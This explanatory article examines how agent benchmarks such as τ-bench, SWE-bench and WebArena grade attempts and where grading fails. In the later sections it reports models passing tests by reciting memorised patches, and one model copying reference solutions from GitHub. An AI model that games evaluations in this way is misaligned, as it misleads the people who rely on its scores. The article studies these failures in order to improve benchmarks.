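# Grading AI agents on tasks that have no single correct answer

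## What is an agentic task, and how is one graded?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling software tools, reading what they return and deciding what to do next. For example, a chatbot replies with advice when asked how to fix a program, but the same model can attempt the repair itself if it is given the program's files and the means to edit and run them. Tasks that require this kind of work are called agentic tasks. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts. The main reported result is usually the percentage of tasks that an agent completed.

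Developers publish these percentages when they release a model. SWE-bench Verified, a set of code repairs, became a standard metric in such announcements, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Franzen's news story *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with the new models' benchmark records and price. Companies that buy access to models also run their own tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, claims that a team with such tests can move to a stronger model in days, while competitors without them need weeks (Anthropic sells the models, so it benefits from quick upgrades). Developers also use the scores to make safety decisions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI matches safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities. In August 2026, internal evaluations and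 expert assessments of an upcoming model, Astra, led OpenAI to pause any work on it that did not yet meet stricter security rules, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By September, after further benchmarks and expert tests, Astra had become the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

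### Three tasks

In a code repair task, the agent receives a bug report and the whole code base, and it must change the code to fix the bug. The report might say, for example, that a program crashes when it opens an empty file. SWE-bench Verified consists of such tasks, drawn from problems that people reported in popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to Anthropic, a repair is graded by running the project's tests, and it passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before.

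In a booking task, the agent does the work of an airline's service desk. A passenger wants to change a reservation, and the agent can reach the airline's records only through an API, a set of functions that one piece of software offers to others. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small airline with 300 flights between 20 American cities, 500 customers, 2,000 reservations and 13 functions for reading and changing these records. A policy document sets out the rules on baggage, refunds and changes, and a second language model plays the passenger.

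The trip plan is modelled on *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). A traveller asks for five days in two cities of one state, within a budget, and may add wishes about food, rooms or transport. The agent has six tools for searching about four million records, including flights, distances, restaurants and hotels, and must write a day-by-day plan. Trained people took twelve minutes on average to write such a plan by hand. A script checks the agent's plan against the traveller's wishes and some common-sense rules, such as that the plan must include transport between cities.

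Repairing code produces edited source files, making a booking changes a database, and planning a trip produces a written document. Benchmark builders need a way to inspect each kind of result, and the methods have little in common.

### One attempt, from instruction to verdict

Anthropic's November 2025 model announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, describes an attempt at an airline task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A distressed passenger with a basic economy ticket wants to fly two days later, but the airline does not allow changes to basic economy flights.

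The *specification* is everything the agent is told about what it must achieve. Here it is the policy document and whatever the passenger says during the conversation. The model that plays the passenger works from a script with a name, a wish and some preferences, and the agent never sees that script.

The agent uses the database only through *tool calls*. To look up the booking, it writes a short piece of structured text that names one of the airline's functions and fills in details such as the reservation number. The *harness* then executes the function and passes the output back to the model as text. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools and limits, runs the attempt and collects the result. Some calls only read the database, and others change it. The *environment* is everything that tool calls can read or change: the reservations in this case, the project's files in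 a code repair, and the travel records for the trip.

The functions in τ-bench enforce some of the airline's rules. For example, the agent gets an error if it tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply other rules itself, such as by working out from the policy how many bags the passenger must pay for and entering that number.

An attempt's *trajectory* is the full record of its steps, tool calls and results. Anthropic published a fragment of this one. In it, the agent first notes that basic economy flights cannot be changed, then finds a clause that lets any reservation, including basic economy, change cabin. Flights in the higher cabins can be changed, so the agent upgraded the passenger first and then moved the flights. This cost the passenger more but broke no written rule.

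When the passenger ends the conversation, a *grader* judges the attempt. The grader may be a test suite, a script, another model or a person. τ²-bench uses a script for its airline tasks, and *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark that borrowed those tasks, describes how it works. The script uses the *reference solution*, the one known correct solution that the benchmark's builders hold, which in this benchmark is a list of actions. It replays those actions on a fresh copy of the database, and the result must be identical to the database the agent left. The agent must also have told the passenger every fact the task requires. Each condition counts as 1 or 0 and the score is their product, so an attempt that meets only one condition scores 0. In an example from Anthropic, an agent may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the grade depends on whether the database contains a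 reservation.

For the distressed passenger, the builders of the task expected a refusal. Opus 4.5 had changed the flights, and the script failed it.

It is unclear whether that verdict was right. Anthropic calls the model's solution legitimate, but it is judging its own product, and its engineering guide describes the same manoeuvre as a loophole. An airline that sells unchangeable tickets cheaply might not want its staff to point out a way around the restriction. But the agent had only the written policy to go by, and that policy permitted both steps, so the agent seems to have done the job as specified. The guide says that two experts working separately would reach the same verdict on a good task, and it is not obvious that two airline managers would agree about this one.

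Yao and colleagues had worked hard to avoid this kind of doubt in the original τ-bench. They wrote each passenger's script so that the policy would allow only one final database state. They then tested each script with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, read the trajectory and tightened the script, repeating this until they could find no more ambiguity. For the retail half of the benchmark, which simulates a shop, they ran every task more than 40 times and looked into those with few or no successes. Trial runs can still miss ambiguities, because a more capable model may take routes that the trial model did not.

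### Why an answer key does not fit

A question like "What is 17 × 24?" is simpler to grade than an agentic task. The benchmark stores the answer, 408, and a few lines of code compare each attempt with it. Multiple-choice questions are even easier to grade because the model can only pick one of the listed letters. In both cases, the grade doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer, and the model can't have damaged anything along the way.

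*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a fundamental difference between older benchmarks and agentic ones. Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois, a co-author, described the problem for a wider audience in a blog post, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*. Agents now do whole jobs, such as fixing a bug in a large code base or planning a trip, and their solutions may be code, API calls or paragraph-long plans. These solutions, in the post's words, "don't fit a fixed answer key". Two programmers can fix the same crash with different code, and two good itineraries may have no hotel in common.

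Kang and his colleagues point out another difficulty. Agentic tasks usually run inside simulated websites, computers or databases, which have faults of their own. A bug may let an agent pass by a shortcut, or it may make the task impossible for any agent, however able. A question on paper has hardly any parts that could break in this way.

The role of the reference solution therefore varies between benchmarks. τ-bench uses it as an answer key for the final database, but not for the agent's words or the order of its steps. For TravelPlanner, Xie and colleagues paid 20 graduate students to write a plan for each of the 1,225 requests, to ensure that every request had at least one plan that met all the constraints. A script then checks the agent's plan against the constraints, so a plan can pass even if it shares nothing with the student's. Anthropic similarly recommends a reference solution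 for every task, both to prove that the task is solvable and to reveal a faulty grader if the solution fails.

### Two conditions for a trustworthy score

A benchmark score is a count of favourable verdicts, and people read it as a measure of ability. Zhu and colleagues point out that two links have to hold for that reading to be sound, and they define each as an "if and only if". (The definitions also underlie a checklist that they wrote for benchmark builders.)

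*Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Some tasks in the airline half of τ-bench don't meet this condition. Their passengers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the unchanged one. Zhu and colleagues submitted an agent that returned nothing, and it passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%), while an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, passed 35%. A task can also lack validity because an agent with the right ability still fails it. Earlier researchers found that in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, limits on how often an agent could make requests kept agents from finishing some tasks.

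Grading has *outcome validity* when the grader passes every attempt in which the agent did the task and no others. The two possible errors are passing a failed attempt and failing a successful one.

- A *false acceptance* is an incorrect attempt that the grader passes. One WebArena task asked for the duration of a route, and the correct answer was 63 minutes. An agent replied "45 + 8 minutes", which makes 53, and the benchmark marked it correct.
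- A *false rejection* is a correct attempt that the grader fails. OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer use, sent agents to a live website and then looked for a page element labelled "search-date". The site's owners had since removed the label, so the check failed agents that had done everything right.

Both errors occur in grading code repairs. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of another repair benchmark, found that some tests required details the instructions never mentioned, and that others could pass an unfinished repair.

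The two conditions are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Zhu and colleagues use the do-nothing agent to illustrate a failure of task validity, but in their detailed findings they attribute the same 38% to breaches of their checks on outcomes. Both descriptions are defensible. If the job was only to leave the database alone, the task was too easy to measure anything, which suggests replacing it. If the job was to tell the passenger that the ticket cannot be changed, the agent failed by saying nothing and the grader wrongly passed it. In that case, the natural fix is to add a check that the agent actually refused.

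False acceptances and false rejections pull a score in opposite directions, and a little arithmetic shows how they combine. Let *p* be the share of tasks that an agent really completes, *r* the share of its correct attempts that the grader rejects, and *a* the share of its incorrect attempts that the grader accepts. The reported score is then

*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

Suppose the grader rejects 10% of successful attempts (*r*) and accepts 15% of failed ones (*a*). An agent that completes 60% of the tasks then scores 54% + 6% = 60%, which is correct even though the grader misjudged 12 tasks in every hundred. A weak agent that completes 5% scores about 19%, and roughly three quarters of that score comes from false acceptances. A strong agent that completes 95% scores only about 86% because of false rejections. Real error rates vary from agent to agent, so the formula can't be used to calculate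 an agent's true completion rate from its published score. It does show that the same faulty grader can overstate a weak agent's performance and understate a strong one's.

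## Why does comparison with one reference answer fail?

The simplest grader is exact match, which accepts an attempt only if the result is identical to a stored answer after minor clean-up, such as removing stray spaces. This works for a question like 17 × 24, but it rejects a lot of correct work on agentic tasks, which can have many correct results.

Let *A* be the set of all acceptable results for a task. For the program that crashes on an empty file, *A* contains every version of the code that handles empty files properly and leaves everything else working. The benchmark's builders hold one member of that set, the reference solution. Call it *g*. People who read the score want to know how often the agent's result lands in *A*, but exact match counts how often the agent produces *g*. The link between the two is

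P(result is *g*) = P(result is in *A*) × P(result is *g*, given that it is in *A*).

The first factor on the right is the agent's success rate. The second is how often a successful agent makes the same choices as the builders, which may have little to do with ability. Suppose one agent succeeds on 80% of its attempts, and its successes are spread evenly over four acceptable results, including *g*. It scores 20% under exact match. Another agent succeeds on only 40% of its attempts, but every success matches *g*, so it scores 40%. The match may occur because the agent's habits come from the same public code as the reference solution.

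An agent whose answer matches the reference answer *g* has succeeded, provided that *g* itself is correct. A mismatch proves failure only when *g* is the sole member of *A*, the set of correct answers. Exact match marks 80 of every 100 attempts by the first agent as failures, but 60 of those 80 were correct.

### Where the other right answers come from

Code is the extreme case, because a programmer can rename a variable, split a function in two or switch to another algorithm without changing what a program does, so every correct repair has endlessly many equivalents. No tool can determine, for all programs, whether the agent's code behaves like the reference. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether that program eventually stops. For any program, we can write a second one that runs it silently and then prints 0. The second program behaves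 like the one-line program "print 0" exactly when the original stops, so a general equivalence checker would also solve the stopping problem. Particular pairs of programs are often easy to prove equivalent, but builders of code benchmarks need a method that works on whatever an agent writes. They therefore run tests, and a test can require a detail that the bug report left open.

An agent can also make the same API calls in different orders. Suppose a passenger wants an extra bag on one reservation, a later flight on a second and a corrected name on a third. The agent can make these three calls in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, and all six leave the same records. Ten independent calls allow more than 3.6 million orders. But a grader can't always ignore order, because some calls depend on others. The agent that helped the basic economy passenger, for example, had to upgrade the cabin before it could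 move the flights. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) wrote in *WebArena* that it is "ubiquitous" for sufficiently complex tasks to have several valid paths. They criticised earlier test environments for comparing the text of an agent's actions with a reference sequence, whether or not the actions achieved the goal.

Multiplying the options for each choice gives the number of acceptable trip plans. If the traveller's budget and wishes leave five suitable hotels in each of the two cities, four workable combinations of transport, and three restaurants for each of five dinners, there are 5 × 5 × 4 × 3⁵ = 24,300 acceptable plans, even without counting choices such as museums. An agent that picked one of these plans at random would always satisfy the traveller but almost never match the stored plan.

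Some requests can be correctly answered in more than one way. In the BIRD benchmark, agents translate questions into database queries, and the grader compares the results of the agent's query with those of a reference query. Zhu and colleagues found a BIRD task that asks for the name, independence year and surface area of "the country with the smallest population". One correct query returns every country that has the lowest population, and another returns only one. If two countries tie, the results differ, and the question gives no reason to prefer either.

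In all these cases, a patient and well-informed person could in principle say what belongs to *A*. That is harder when people disagree about quality. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a response may be acceptable to a product manager but not to a technical lead. Similarly, one traveller will take a 6 a.m. flight to save $40, while another would call the same plan useless. Each traveller has a different *A*, and the agent cannot tell which one applies unless the request states the preference.

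### The test-oracle problem

Software testers ran into this difficulty long before agents existed. Running a program on an input is easy, but something then has to decide whether the output is right. Testers call this a *test oracle*, a term William Howden introduced in 1978. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues surveyed 694 publications on oracles and related topics from 1978 to 2012. They concluded that researchers had made much more progress on generating test inputs automatically than on checking the outputs.

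Barr and colleagues' definitions fit agent benchmarks well. The *ground truth* is a perfect oracle that always gives the right verdict, but it is available only in the most trivial cases. A real oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, so it makes no false acceptances, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct, so it makes no false rejections. Exact match against a correct *g* is sound but, on most agentic tasks, badly incomplete. According to Barr and colleagues, oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete. A builder who loosens the comparison to accept more of *A* should therefore expect to accept some wrong results as well.

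*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) applies this vocabulary to agent evaluation, with the agent as the system under test and the benchmark's scoring function as the oracle. The benchmark it examines checks the final database and then looks for required strings in the agent's reply. The database check works whatever language the conversation is in, but the string check does not, so two parts of one oracle can fail under different conditions. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, counts validating the oracle as part of the testing problem.

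The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker, quoted by the software-testing site DevelopSense, observed that testers can often tell that a result is incorrect "without actually knowing the correct answer". The site gives the example of the cosine function, whose values lie between −1 and 1, so a program that reports the cosine of 72 as 4.2 must be wrong. Similarly, a trip plan that exceeds the budget is outside *A* whatever else it contains. Such checks narrow down *A* without anyone having to list its members, but they catch only the faults they test for, so a plan can be within budget and still be terrible. Barr and colleagues regard people as the last resort for judging what no rule covers, because a person may know the informal expectations and norms that nobody wrote down.

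### How false rejections can reverse a ranking

It is tempting to think that a grader's errors affect all agents alike, so that the scores are too low but the ranking is sound. The score formula from the previous section shows when that is true, once its terms are rearranged:

score = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + *p*(1 − *r* − *a*).

If *r* and *a* are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1, a higher *p* always gives a higher score, so the ranking stays correct, but the gaps between scores shrink. For example, with *r* = 0.10 and *a* = 0.15, a true lead of 10 points appears as 7.5.

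The trouble starts when the error rates differ between agents, and with a single reference answer there is every reason for them to differ. Some agents solve problems in the conventional way and others don't. Take two agents and a grader that accepts 10% of the failed attempts of both:

| | True success rate (*p*) | False rejections (*r*) | False acceptances (*a*) | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
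| Agent X | 60% | 20% | 10% | 48% + 4% = 52% |
| Agent Y | 55% | 5% | 10% | 52.25% + 4.5% = 56.75% |

X is the better agent by 5 points but appears worse by 4.75. Any rejection rate above about 12% for X, not just 20%, would put Y ahead. A bigger benchmark wouldn't help, because adding tasks reduces the luck in a score, which here would only make the wrong order look more certain.

These numbers are invented, but real graders also reject correct work at unequal rates. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model, GPT-5.5, on 165 selected WebArena tasks in four set-ups, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without written hints about procedure. Reviewers then looked for real successes among the runs that the automatic grader had failed. The grader had rejected between 15.5% and 24.6% of the true successes, depending on the set-up.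 Common causes were strict formatting and changes to a website that the final check missed. Some agents also reached a valid result but ended the run in a way the grader didn't accept.

The effect on comparisons was large. Without hints, GPT-5.5 passed 49 tasks with 15 steps but only 43 with 25, suggesting that extra steps did harm. After review, the totals were 58 and 57. With 15 steps, GPT-5.5 had passed 49 tasks both with and without hints. Review raised the totals to 61 with hints and 58 without them, although a difference of three tasks could easily be chance. Review did not reverse the ranking of the four set-ups. Because the reviewers checked only the failures, Gan and colleagues could not count wrong answers that had been passed, so the corrected totals may be somewhat too high.

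Errors in the reference answers also make rankings less certain. When Zhu and colleagues recalculated BIRD's leaderboard to allow for these errors, the first-place system's true rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 13th.

### Setting only questions with one short answer

If exact match works when *g* is the only member of *A*, benchmark builders could avoid these problems by setting only such tasks. The agent would still have to search, calculate and use tools, but its final answer would be a single word or number.

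One of the 466 questions in *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) asks how many people enrolled in a clinical trial of acne patients with the bacterium *H. pylori*, which ran from January to May 2018, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. The answer is 90. An agent can find it by any route, and a script can check it instantly. The design borrows from "proof of work" schemes in computer security, which set problems that take a lot of work to solve but are easy to verify.

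Comparison with one reference answer worked well for GAIA. The benchmark needs neither a human grader nor a model judge, and for several years it separated strong agents from weak ones. In 2023, people answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins answered 15% correctly. The best agent in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) scored 64.8% on the 165 public questions.

Ensuring that each question had only one answer took work, however. Two further annotators answered each question independently, and a question passed if all three answers agreed. Only 68% passed as first written, and the rest were corrected or dropped. Each question took about two hours of annotators' time in total. About a third of the questions failed even though their writers were aiming for a single answer, which suggests that writers have trouble seeing ambiguity in their own questions. Larger tasks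 leave far more room for ambiguity, so their builders can hardly expect to do better on a first draft.

Mialon and colleagues also acknowledge that some GAIA questions sound unnatural because they need so much detail to exclude every answer but one. One is about the butterfat in a pint of ice cream relative to US federal standards "as reported by Wikipedia in 2020". Real users leave such details out, and GAIA doesn't test how well an assistant copes with that by citing its sources or choosing the most trustworthy one.

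To avoid spamming real websites, GAIA also excludes tasks that require an agent to change something, such as uploading a file, posting a comment or booking a meeting. None of the three running examples would fit in GAIA. An agent might correctly answer a GAIA-style question about the cost of moving a passenger's flight without being able to move the flight.

A short answer also gives little information about how the agent reached it. Two mistakes can cancel out, or the model may remember a fact it was supposed to look up. GPT-4 without any tools answered some questions for which the annotators had needed to browse the web, mostly because it had memorised the necessary pieces. Those answers were correct, but they count as false acceptances if the benchmark is meant to test web browsing. Mialon and colleagues considered grading the agents' steps too, but decided against it because a question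 with one right answer can still be solved in different ways, and they saw no simple way to grade them.

### Comparing strings is harder than it looks

Even when a question has one right answer, the grader has to recognise it. One GAIA question asks for an astronaut's surname and his minutes in space, and tells the agent to use commas as thousands separators. The stored answer is "White; 5876", without a comma. GAIA's script cleans up answers before comparing them, so whether it accepts "5,876" from an agent that followed the instruction depends on how the clean-up treats the comma.

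Zhou and colleagues gave WebArena three ways to compare a written answer with the stored one. The function *exact_match* checks that the two are identical, *must_include* checks only that the answer contains the stored text, and *fuzzy_match* uses a language model, GPT-4 in the original version, to judge whether the two mean the same thing. *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on a web agent, counts 176 WebArena tasks that use *must_include* and 45 that use *exact_match*.

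Searching an answer for a required string allows for different wording, such as "the email is" or "you can reach her at". But it also accepts an answer that denies the correct fact, since that contains the same words, and an answer that lists every possibility. On τ-bench, which also searches replies for required text, Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that output all the data. It passed 40% of the airline tasks, against 38% for the agent that did nothing, and 9.6% of the shop tasks, against 6%.

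The model judge was supposed to handle answers whose format varies, such as "2h58min" and "2 hours 58 minutes", and Zhou and colleagues reported that it did so almost perfectly. Yet it accepted "45 + 8 minutes" for a journey of 63 minutes. The agent had given 45 minutes for the walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and 8 for the drive on to Boston's Logan airport. A plain search for "63" would have rejected the reply. The builders loosened the comparison to accept more correct wordings, but this also let a wrong number through, which illustrates the trade-off between soundness and completeness.

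Kang writes in a blog post that such flaws misestimate agents' performance on WebArena by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points, while the paper behind the post gives a range of 1.4 to 5.2 and specifies that the error is an overestimate. But Gan and colleagues found that the automatic grader understated GPT-5.5's success by 5.5 to 8.5 points. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) also report false rejections, having judged 5 of 23 WebArena runs graded as failures to be correct. These results are compatible because the studies used different agents and looked for different errors, but they mean that adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct a WebArena score.

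Benchmark builders have since improved the comparisons. In *TimeWarp* (2026), another web benchmark, the grading script ignores accents, capitalization and stray punctuation, converts "thirteen" to 13, and searches only for whole words, so "10" no longer matches "100". *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 original tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced substring matching with comparisons suited to each type of answer. For the one agent it reports, these changes reduced false rejections by about 11%.

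WebArena Verified checks tasks that change a website by inspecting the requests that the agent's browser sends. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent, Baya, that works through APIs instead of a browser. Baya can create a forum post as the task requires, but the check doesn't recognise the post because the expected browser request never occurs. Baya's developers had to build a separate harness that gives credit for the result whether the agent uses a browser or APIs.

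## Why do hidden tests reject correct code?

Code repair benchmarks check an agent's code with *hidden tests*, programs that the agent never sees, instead of comparing it with the reference solution. Any repair that works should pass, but the hidden tests in two of the most widely quoted benchmarks reject a good deal of correct code, largely because of where the tests came from.

### How SWE-bench grades a repair

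SWE-bench, released in 2023, set the pattern for later benchmarks. It uses *issues*, which are problems reported on GitHub, from 12 open-source Python projects. Developers had already fixed each issue through a *pull request*, a set of changes submitted for the project's maintainers to review. Each pull request contains both the fix, which serves as the reference solution, and tests for it.

The agent receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the project's code from just before the fix. It has to produce a *patch*, a set of changes to the files. The harness applies the patch and runs two groups of tests, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains:

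- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once the developers' own fix is in place. They check that the bug has gone.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after that fix. They are regression tests, which check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

A patch must pass both groups of tests. For the program that crashes on an empty file, a fail-to-pass test might open an empty file and check that the program keeps running, while the regression tests might open ordinary files.

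The builders chose fail-to-pass tests that the reference solution passes, but they had no assurance that every other acceptable repair would pass them too. Any acceptable repair that fails the tests is falsely rejected.

The developers wrote the tests to confirm that one repair worked, so they had little reason to think about the rest of *A*. They also wrote for colleagues who could ask questions. OpenAI noted in its July 2026 audit that issues and pull requests often come out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the description, code and tests don't always match. An agent given only the opening message doesn't see the rest of the exchange.

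The issue in one SWE-bench task came from a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, who noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether he was missing something. The developers decided to retire the setting and warn anyone who used it. The test requires that warning in the exact words the developers chose while discussing the pull request. OpenAI pointed out that an agent could hardly have passed after reading only the issue.

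### Correct repairs that fail

Pylint checks Python code for mistakes, and one of its tools, pyreverse, draws diagrams of a program's classes. In the task pylint-4551, a user reports that pyreverse ignores type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The user would like to see "something like" `a : String` in the diagram. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and their test file begins by importing it. That name doesn't appear in the user's report. If an agent puts the same logic in a function with another name, or in an existing function, the import fails and none of the tests in that file run, so the agent fails even if its diagrams are correct.

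The second case concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Its `SelectDateWidget` lets a visitor choose a year, a month and a day from menus. The task in django-16667 is to stop the widget from crashing when a request contains an enormous number for one of the three. The developers' version returns the string "0-0-0" for such input, and the test accepts nothing else. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, describe a reasonable alternative, which is to return whatever the visitor submitted, as the widget already does for other invalid dates. This also stops the crash, but the test rejects it.

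Both tasks have an *overspecified test*, one that requires a detail the specification leaves open. OpenAI calls tests like pylint-4551's "narrow" because they enforce one way of writing the repair, and calls tests "wide" if they check extra functions the agent wasn't asked to provide. In sympy-18199, for example, a single pull request fixed three faults in one mathematical function, but the task describes only the last of them. Models often repaired that fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The tests were sensible for the original pull request but became unfair when the benchmark's builders paired them with an issue that covered only one of the three faults.

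### The clean-up of 2024 and the audit of 2026

OpenAI knew about these problems in 2024 and tried to remove them. It had 93 Python developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people on each. They rated the severity of problems in the issue and in the fail-to-pass tests from 0 to 3, and OpenAI excluded a task if any reviewer gave either one a 2 or 3. The reviewers faulted 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague issues. These and other problems ruled out 68.3% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

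GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Average scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original tests had understated what the agents could do. A larger share of easy tasks could also have contributed to the increase.

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score moving from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It picked out 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. A further team checked every problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

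| Main flaw | Share of the 138 audited tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

The 59.4% figure applies to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, not to all 500 in SWE-bench Verified. About 82 tasks were found to be flawed, or 16% of the full benchmark. OpenAI chose the 138 because a strong model kept failing them, and unfair tests can cause such failures, so flawed tasks were bound to be more common in that group. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, some of which may also have flaws. The true share for the whole benchmark is therefore probably above 16% and likely far below 59%.

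### Passing an unfair test from memory

Models passed some of those 82 tasks, which would have capped scores at 83.6% if they had all been impossible. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company had classed as almost impossible. In one of these, django-14725, the tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning mentions an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", which are Django versions. It had apparently learned the name from Django's release notes.

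OpenAI then tested more widely for memorised solutions by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes. GPT-5.2 gave the exact reference patch for one task after seeing a snippet of its description, and Gemini 3 Flash recited another task's text and patch when given little more than its ID number. SWE-bench uses public projects, which many developers train models on.

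Memorization can therefore distort rankings, because the tests will reject fewer correct repairs from a model that has memorized `edit_only` than from an equally skilled model that hasn't. OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. It stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It also called for more privately written tasks, such as those in its own GDPval, which human reviewers grade.

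### The same fault in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript. Many of its reference solutions change several files. Its builders tried to prevent unfair tests by having people supplement each issue with a list of requirements and a description of the functions the tests would call.

Five months after recommending this benchmark, OpenAI published an audit of it too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and two separate reviews then checked those 286. In one, agents examined the code, ran the tests and studied failed attempts before a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the whole public benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task, and they found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark. Neither review could catch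 a broken task that the filter had missed.

One of the broken tasks involves writing out a book's table of contents. The instructions specify the spacing and give examples that begin with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly fails. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Yet the best models had reached 80.3% on the same tasks, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If all 249 tasks that the engineers called broken had been impossible, no model could have scored above 65.9%. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 105 of those 249.

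Part of the explanation is that "broken" covers faults that make a task easier to pass as well as faults that make it harder. In 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks, the most common fault the engineers named was tests that check too little. An overspecified test also rejects only some correct repairs. An agent may still pass if it happens to choose the same error message as the developers, or copies the style of a similar one nearby.

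Other passes may depend on finding or remembering the answer. In its February audit, OpenAI found memorised material from Pro, though much less than from Verified, and no model reproduced a complete reference patch. Agents with internet access can look the answer up instead. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that one leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. They don't name the model, so it may not be the one that scored 80.3%, but the result shows how an agent can pass a test whose requirements it was never told.

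### Finding overspecified tests with model judges

Audits by engineers are slow and expensive. Aggarwal and Hu used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for overspecified tests. They gave each model a task's specification and tests, but not the reference solution or the rest of the code. They told it to imagine several competent developers who knew the project and had read the specification, but had not seen the tests or the original fix. The model then had to judge whether, if each developer wrote a correct repair, all of those repairs would pass the fail-to-pass tests.

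The judges answered on a scale from 1 to 4, which Aggarwal and Hu call the *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. A score of 1 means the tests check almost exactly what the issue describes, and a 2 means they add only what a careful reader would infer. A 3 means the tests require one visible choice among several valid ones, such as the wording of an error message. A 4 means they depend on how the developers wrote the repair, for example on a private function or an unmentioned name. A task counted as overspecified when both judges gave it a 3 or 4.

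Aggarwal and Hu measured the judges' accuracy on tasks already known to be overspecified or sound. The overspecified tasks were ones that OpenAI's reviewers had unanimously faulted in 2024 and SWE-Bench Pro tasks that other researchers had later repaired. The sound tasks were Verified tasks that no reviewer had faulted and that at least 90% of the top 30 submissions had solved, with differing patches. Aggarwal and Hu used some of these tasks to develop the judges' instructions, then ran the judges once on the remaining 206. The judges caught 100 of 112 overspecified tasks (89%) and wrongly flagged 4 of 94 sound ones (4%). On Pro, they caught only 78% of the overspecified tasks. The collection contains only clear cases, so the judges' accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown.

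The judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in Pro (35%). The figure for Pro is less certain because Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks they knew to be sound. On Verified, the top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tended to be harder, but the gap exceeded 50 percentage points at every level of difficulty.

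Even so, a patch that fails an overspecified test may be wrong. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests, changing only what the specification left open. They kept a loosened test only if the unrepaired code still failed it and the reference solution and previously passing patches still passed it. They then regraded 2,186 patches from the top 30 submissions. These patches had failed the fail-to-pass tests without breaking any regression test, and 1,331 (61%) now passed.

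Some of the newly accepted patches look plainly correct. In django-11790, a login form had lost its limit on username length. The original test checks that the program stores the limit as the number 255. One rejected patch stored it as the text "255", which produces the same web page. The pylint-4661 issue is a request for Pylint to follow a standard that puts data in one folder, but the original test requires a different folder. All of the top 30 submissions failed that test and passed the loosened one.

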